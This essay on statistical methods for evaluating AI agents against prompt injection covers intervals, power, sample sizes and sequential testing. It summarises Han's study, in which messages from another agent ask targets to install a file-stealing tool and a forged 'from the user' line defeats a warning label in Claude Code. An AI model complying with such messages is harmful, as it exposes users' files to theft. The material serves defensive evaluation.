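In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) attacks AI agents through messages from another agent. Each message asks the target to install a tool that would let the attacker steal a file. Han tests whether a label on the message makes the target refuse, and whether the attacker can defeat the label by adding a forged line to claim that the message came straight from the user. The experiment has 60 cells of 20 trials, one for each combination of three agent programs, five language models, two labels (strong and weak) and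 two versions of the attack.

Han calculates a minimum detectable difference of about 43 percentage points with 20 trials per cell and about 19 with 100. The formula derived earlier for unmatched cells near 50% gives almost the same values, and 31 points for 40 trials. Han therefore calls the 20-trial cells descriptive and draws most conclusions from larger groups, such as the 100 trials pooled from the five models. In these groups, a strong warning label lowered the share of trials in which the agent at least partly complied with the request from 84% to 28% in one program, OpenClaw, and from 74% to 13% in another, Claude Code.

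Lee (2026) applies a similar rule to ordinary questions in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, a study of routers, which are programs that choose which language model should answer each query. Fourteen models answered 294 questions, 14 for each combination of seven task types and three languages. One question changes a cell's score by 7.1 percentage points, so Lee bases no claim on a single cell and treats the cells as parts of a total.

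The rule discourages readers from ranking cells that differ only by chance. It also reflects that a sampling interval leaves out some kinds of variation. When Han repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenClaw had no label, again with 100 trials, the share of attacks that stole the file rose from 35% to 73%. The interval doesn't cover unannounced changes to the models, a lower limit on output length or the make-up of the older sample, all of which may have contributed to the rise.

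### Large effects in small cells

Even a cell of 20 can show a large effect, and some of the clearest results in *The Envelope Layer* come from cells that the paper calls descriptive. In Claude Code with the strong label, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went along with 2 of 20 ordinary attacks and 17 of 20 attacks with the forged line. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.000003, and the Newcombe interval for the increase is 46 to 87 points. In OpenClaw, the same model went along with 2 of 20 ordinary attacks and 1 of 20 with the forged line. The forged line raised the rate by 75 points in Claude Code and lowered it by 5 in OpenClaw. This interaction of 80 points has a standard error of 13, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

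Pooling the three programs gives an average increase of 30 points. A reader who saw only that figure would miss that the forged line defeats the label in Claude Code and apparently has no effect in OpenClaw.

A cell here is one task pair run 20 times with the same attack script, so the intervals describe only how often that script works. They don't show how often similar attacks would work, and pooling five models does not widen the range of attacks.

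An interval also helps describe a cell's result. "10%" alone looks more precise than "2 of 20, 2.8% to 30.1%", which shows how little the cell establishes. Leaving out the intervals makes readers more likely to trust small cells too much. It is better to print an interval for every cell and limit the claims to planned comparisons.

Calling a cell descriptive doesn't stop authors from relying on it either. In another part of the study, Han gave agents memories of past attacks and concluded that a memory of success and a memory of failure usually cancel out, with one exception. In that group, the agent went along with 11 of 20 attacks when it had no memories, and with 16 or 18 of 20 when it had both, depending on their order. The p-values are 0.18 and 0.031, and neither would be significant after adjustment for the 16 comparisons in that experiment.

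Lee also uses single cells to build a table that assigns one model to each combination of task type and language. For coding questions in Korean, Lee assigns an expensive model that led by three questions out of 14, and this choice accounts for 88% of the table's running cost. The p-value for a three-question lead can't be below 0.25, even if no question favored the other model. Lee acknowledges choosing and scoring the table on the same questions. A cell of 14 questions is weak evidence, though a decision may have to rest on it when nothing better is available.

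### What published guidance asks for

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, describes a set of voluntary practices in three sections, one of which covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

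Anthropic published advice on safety evaluations on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists its three priorities: deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

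In its paper checklist, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. It also asks them to explain how they calculated the error bars and which source of variation these capture, and to avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. This is a reason to avoid the Wald interval when few attacks succeed, because it can extend below zero.

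*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the planning stage. It recommends power analysis and a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against the budget. Government institutes from ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, produced the guide. Its formal scope excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards and tests of agents, and so excludes a grid of attacks on a defended agent, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

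### What a reader needs to check a result

The most useful addition to this advice, and the easiest, is to print counts beside percentages so that readers can check a claim about two cells. A rate of 10% could be 4 of 40 or 95 of 949, and with the counts a reader can calculate any interval they prefer. The evaluator should also name the interval method and its confidence level, because methods can give very different upper limits when no attack succeeds.

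For matched comparisons, the evaluator should report the discordant counts in each direction. Every report should also give the number of distinct user tasks and injection tasks, and how many times each pair ran, so that readers can assess clustering. The evaluator should say whether the rate refers to these pairs alone or to all pairs like them, a distinction NIST draws in its report AI 800-3.

Rerunning an evaluation shows how much its scores change when the setup stays the same. Lee ran all 4,116 combinations of model and question twice at temperature zero with the same seed, and 221 of the scores changed (5.4%). Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 in 294 questions. Lee treats any accuracy difference of 5.4% or less as unresolved. This threshold is strict for random variation between runs, because 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right,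 so their effects on accuracy mostly cancel. But it doesn't account for the choice of questions, so a larger difference might still disappear on a new set.

Excluding some answers can change which model ranks first. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 answered 245 of the 294 questions correctly in both runs, and Qwen3.7 Plus answered 238. Claude leads by seven questions if answers that hit the limit on output length count as wrong. If the evaluator excludes them, Qwen leads with 238 of 280 (85.0%) against 245 of 291 (84.2%), because it hit the limit more often. Lee's main analysis counts such answers as wrong and excludes only failures of the testing infrastructure, after three retries. This is a sensible default for agents as well, provided the evaluator reports each kind of failure separately, because an attack that fails when the agent crashes is little evidence about the defence.

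Finally, readers need to know how many comparisons the evaluator made and which ones were planned. A dated record is better evidence of planning than a statement in the paper. Lee recorded the scoring rules in a dated file before the main runs, but had no such record for the rule that a router was worth building only if it could gain at least five points. Lee acknowledges in the paper that readers must take the timing of that rule on trust.

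### A specimen row

This row uses the earlier Swahili example, with a 7–1 split and invented utility figures.

| Language | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defence | Stopped / new | Drop in points | Mid-p value | Utility, no defence / defence | User tasks lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 10/40, 25.0% (14.2% to 40.2%) | 4/40, 10.0% (4.0% to 23.1%) | 7 / 1 | 15.0 (1.6 to 29.0) | 0.039 | 33/40 / 31/40 | 3 / 1 |

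A note below the table would explain that the rates have 95% Wilson intervals and the drop has a Newcombe interval. It would also report that the forty pairs used different user tasks, that each pair was run once, that nothing was excluded, and that 15 comparisons between a defended and an undefended cell were planned.

It would be an overclaim to write, "The defence cuts attacks in Swahili by 60% without reducing utility." The counts do fall by 60%, but the sentence leaves out how uncertain that figure is and describes a small observed loss of utility as no loss.

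The data support a longer statement: "On the same forty task pairs, 10 attacks succeeded without the defence and 4 with it, a drop of 15 points (95% interval 1.6 to 29.0). The drop is not significant after a Bonferroni adjustment for 15 comparisons. The agent completed two fewer user tasks with the defence, and the data are compatible with a true loss of up to 16 points."

### How many task pairs a comparison needs

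The formula for the minimum detectable difference also works in reverse. For a matched comparison with 80% power at the 5% level, the approximate number of task pairs is

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where δ is the true difference, d is the share of pairs that are discordant, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². This version leaves out a small term, which makes it slightly cautious. If a defence stops the attack on 15% of pairs and lets in a new one on 5%, then d is 20%, δ is 10 points, and the evaluator needs about 157 pairs. The exact McNemar test needs roughly 175 because it is conservative.

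For unmatched cells, the number of trials in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

When both rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 392 trials per unmatched cell, or 784 in total. The matched design needs 314. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, unmatched cells need about 196 trials each, so evaluators should base the sample size on the rates they expect.

The table assumes that the defence lets in new attacks on 5% of the pairs in the matched design.

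| True difference | Matched pairs | Unmatched trials per cell, rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 59 | 98 |
| 15 points | 87 | 174 |
| 10 points | 157 | 392 |
| 5 points | 471 | 1,570 |

The hardest quantity to guess is d. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 25% to 15%, d could be 10%, when the defence only helps, or about 33%, when the outcomes in the two cells are unrelated. The required number of pairs therefore ranges from 78 to 255. If 8 of 40 pilot pairs are discordant, the Wilson interval for d is 10.5% to 34.8%, so a pilot of that size barely narrows the range. It is safer to plan for a value of d near the upper end.

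Clustering raises the required number of pairs further. Spreading 157 pairs over AgentDojo's 40 Workspace user tasks makes each task a cluster of about four pairs. If the differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about 200 pairs.

### Dividing 800 trials

An evaluator who can run 800 trials could split them into twenty cells of 40 or five cells of 160. The larger cells would have roughly half the uncertainty.

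| | Twenty cells of 40 | Five cells of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval for an observed 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 6.2% to 15.6% |
| Wilson upper limit after no successes | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| Minimum detectable difference, matched, with 5% new successes | 27 points | 10 points |
| Minimum detectable difference, unmatched, rates near 50% | 31 points | 16 points |
| Minimum detectable interaction, unmatched, rates near 50% | 44 points | 22 points |

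Five cells are enough to test one language without a defence and with each of four defences. This design is better for ranking defences or showing that an attack success rate is below 5%. Twenty cells could cover five languages, each without a defence and with each of three defences. This is better for finding a serious failure in an unexpected place, because an evaluator who tests only English would never see a failure in Swahili, however many trials the English cells have. If the true rate in one cell is 50%, forty trials produce more than ten successes 99.9% of the time, compared with only about 0.15% of the time if the true rate is 10%.

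The larger grid also loses less precision than the table suggests if the claim is about an average across languages. Across five languages, each defence has 200 trials. If these use 200 different task pairs, and each pair also runs without the defence in the same language, the evaluator can detect an average effect of about 9 points. Using the same forty pairs in every language would make the average less precise, but it would allow matched comparisons between languages. The evaluator has to decide whether the average or the comparison between languages matters more before choosing the pairs. An average can also hide opposite effects, as it did for the forged line in Claude Code and OpenClaw.

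A compromise is to use half the trials for a search. The evaluator first runs twenty cells of 20 and picks the language where a defence looks weakest. The other 400 trials then go to four cells of 100, which test that language and English, each with and without the defence. If the attack fails without the defence but succeeds with it on 5% of pairs, the matched comparison within either language can detect a difference of about 14 percentage points.

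The second stage must use new task pairs, and the final test should include only those. The evaluator picked the language because its first result was bad, so that result probably exaggerates the weakness, and including it would bias the final test in the same direction. At rates near 50%, unmatched cells of 100 could detect only interactions of about 28 points or more, so the evaluator should treat a smaller gap between the languages as a lead to follow up.

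### Adding trials until the result is significant

An evaluator who gets a p-value of 0.07 after forty task pairs may want to run forty more and test again. But the p-value calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the sample size without looking at the results. Someone who keeps adding pairs and testing until the p-value falls below 0.05 has another chance of getting a false positive with each test.

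If the defence has no effect, a single normal test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. Retesting all the data after each new batch of equal size raises the chance of at least one false positive to 8.3% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. An evaluator who kept testing new batches forever would be certain to get a significant result eventually. The exact McNemar test starts from a lower false positive rate, but repeated testing raises it in the same way. Stopping at a favourable moment also tends to exaggerate the effect.

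A sequential design allows early stopping by setting the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. The simplest version is a Bonferroni adjustment, which for five planned tests uses a threshold of 0.01 each time. Pocock's method, from 1977, accounts for the overlap between the tests and uses 0.0158. O'Brien and Fleming's method, from 1979, starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the fifth test. The evaluator can stop early if the effect is large, but the maximum sample must be larger than in a fixed design, by roughly a fifth with Pocock's thresholds. The thresholds are approximate for small counts of discordant pairs, so it is useful to check the planned design by simulation.

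An evaluator can't choose a sequential design after seeing a promising p-value, but can still use the first forty pairs as a pilot. The evaluator can use the pilot's rough value for d to set a new sample size, then run that many new task pairs and test them once. AgentDojo has 949 pairs, which leaves enough for this, although many of the new pairs will share user tasks or injection tasks with the pilot.
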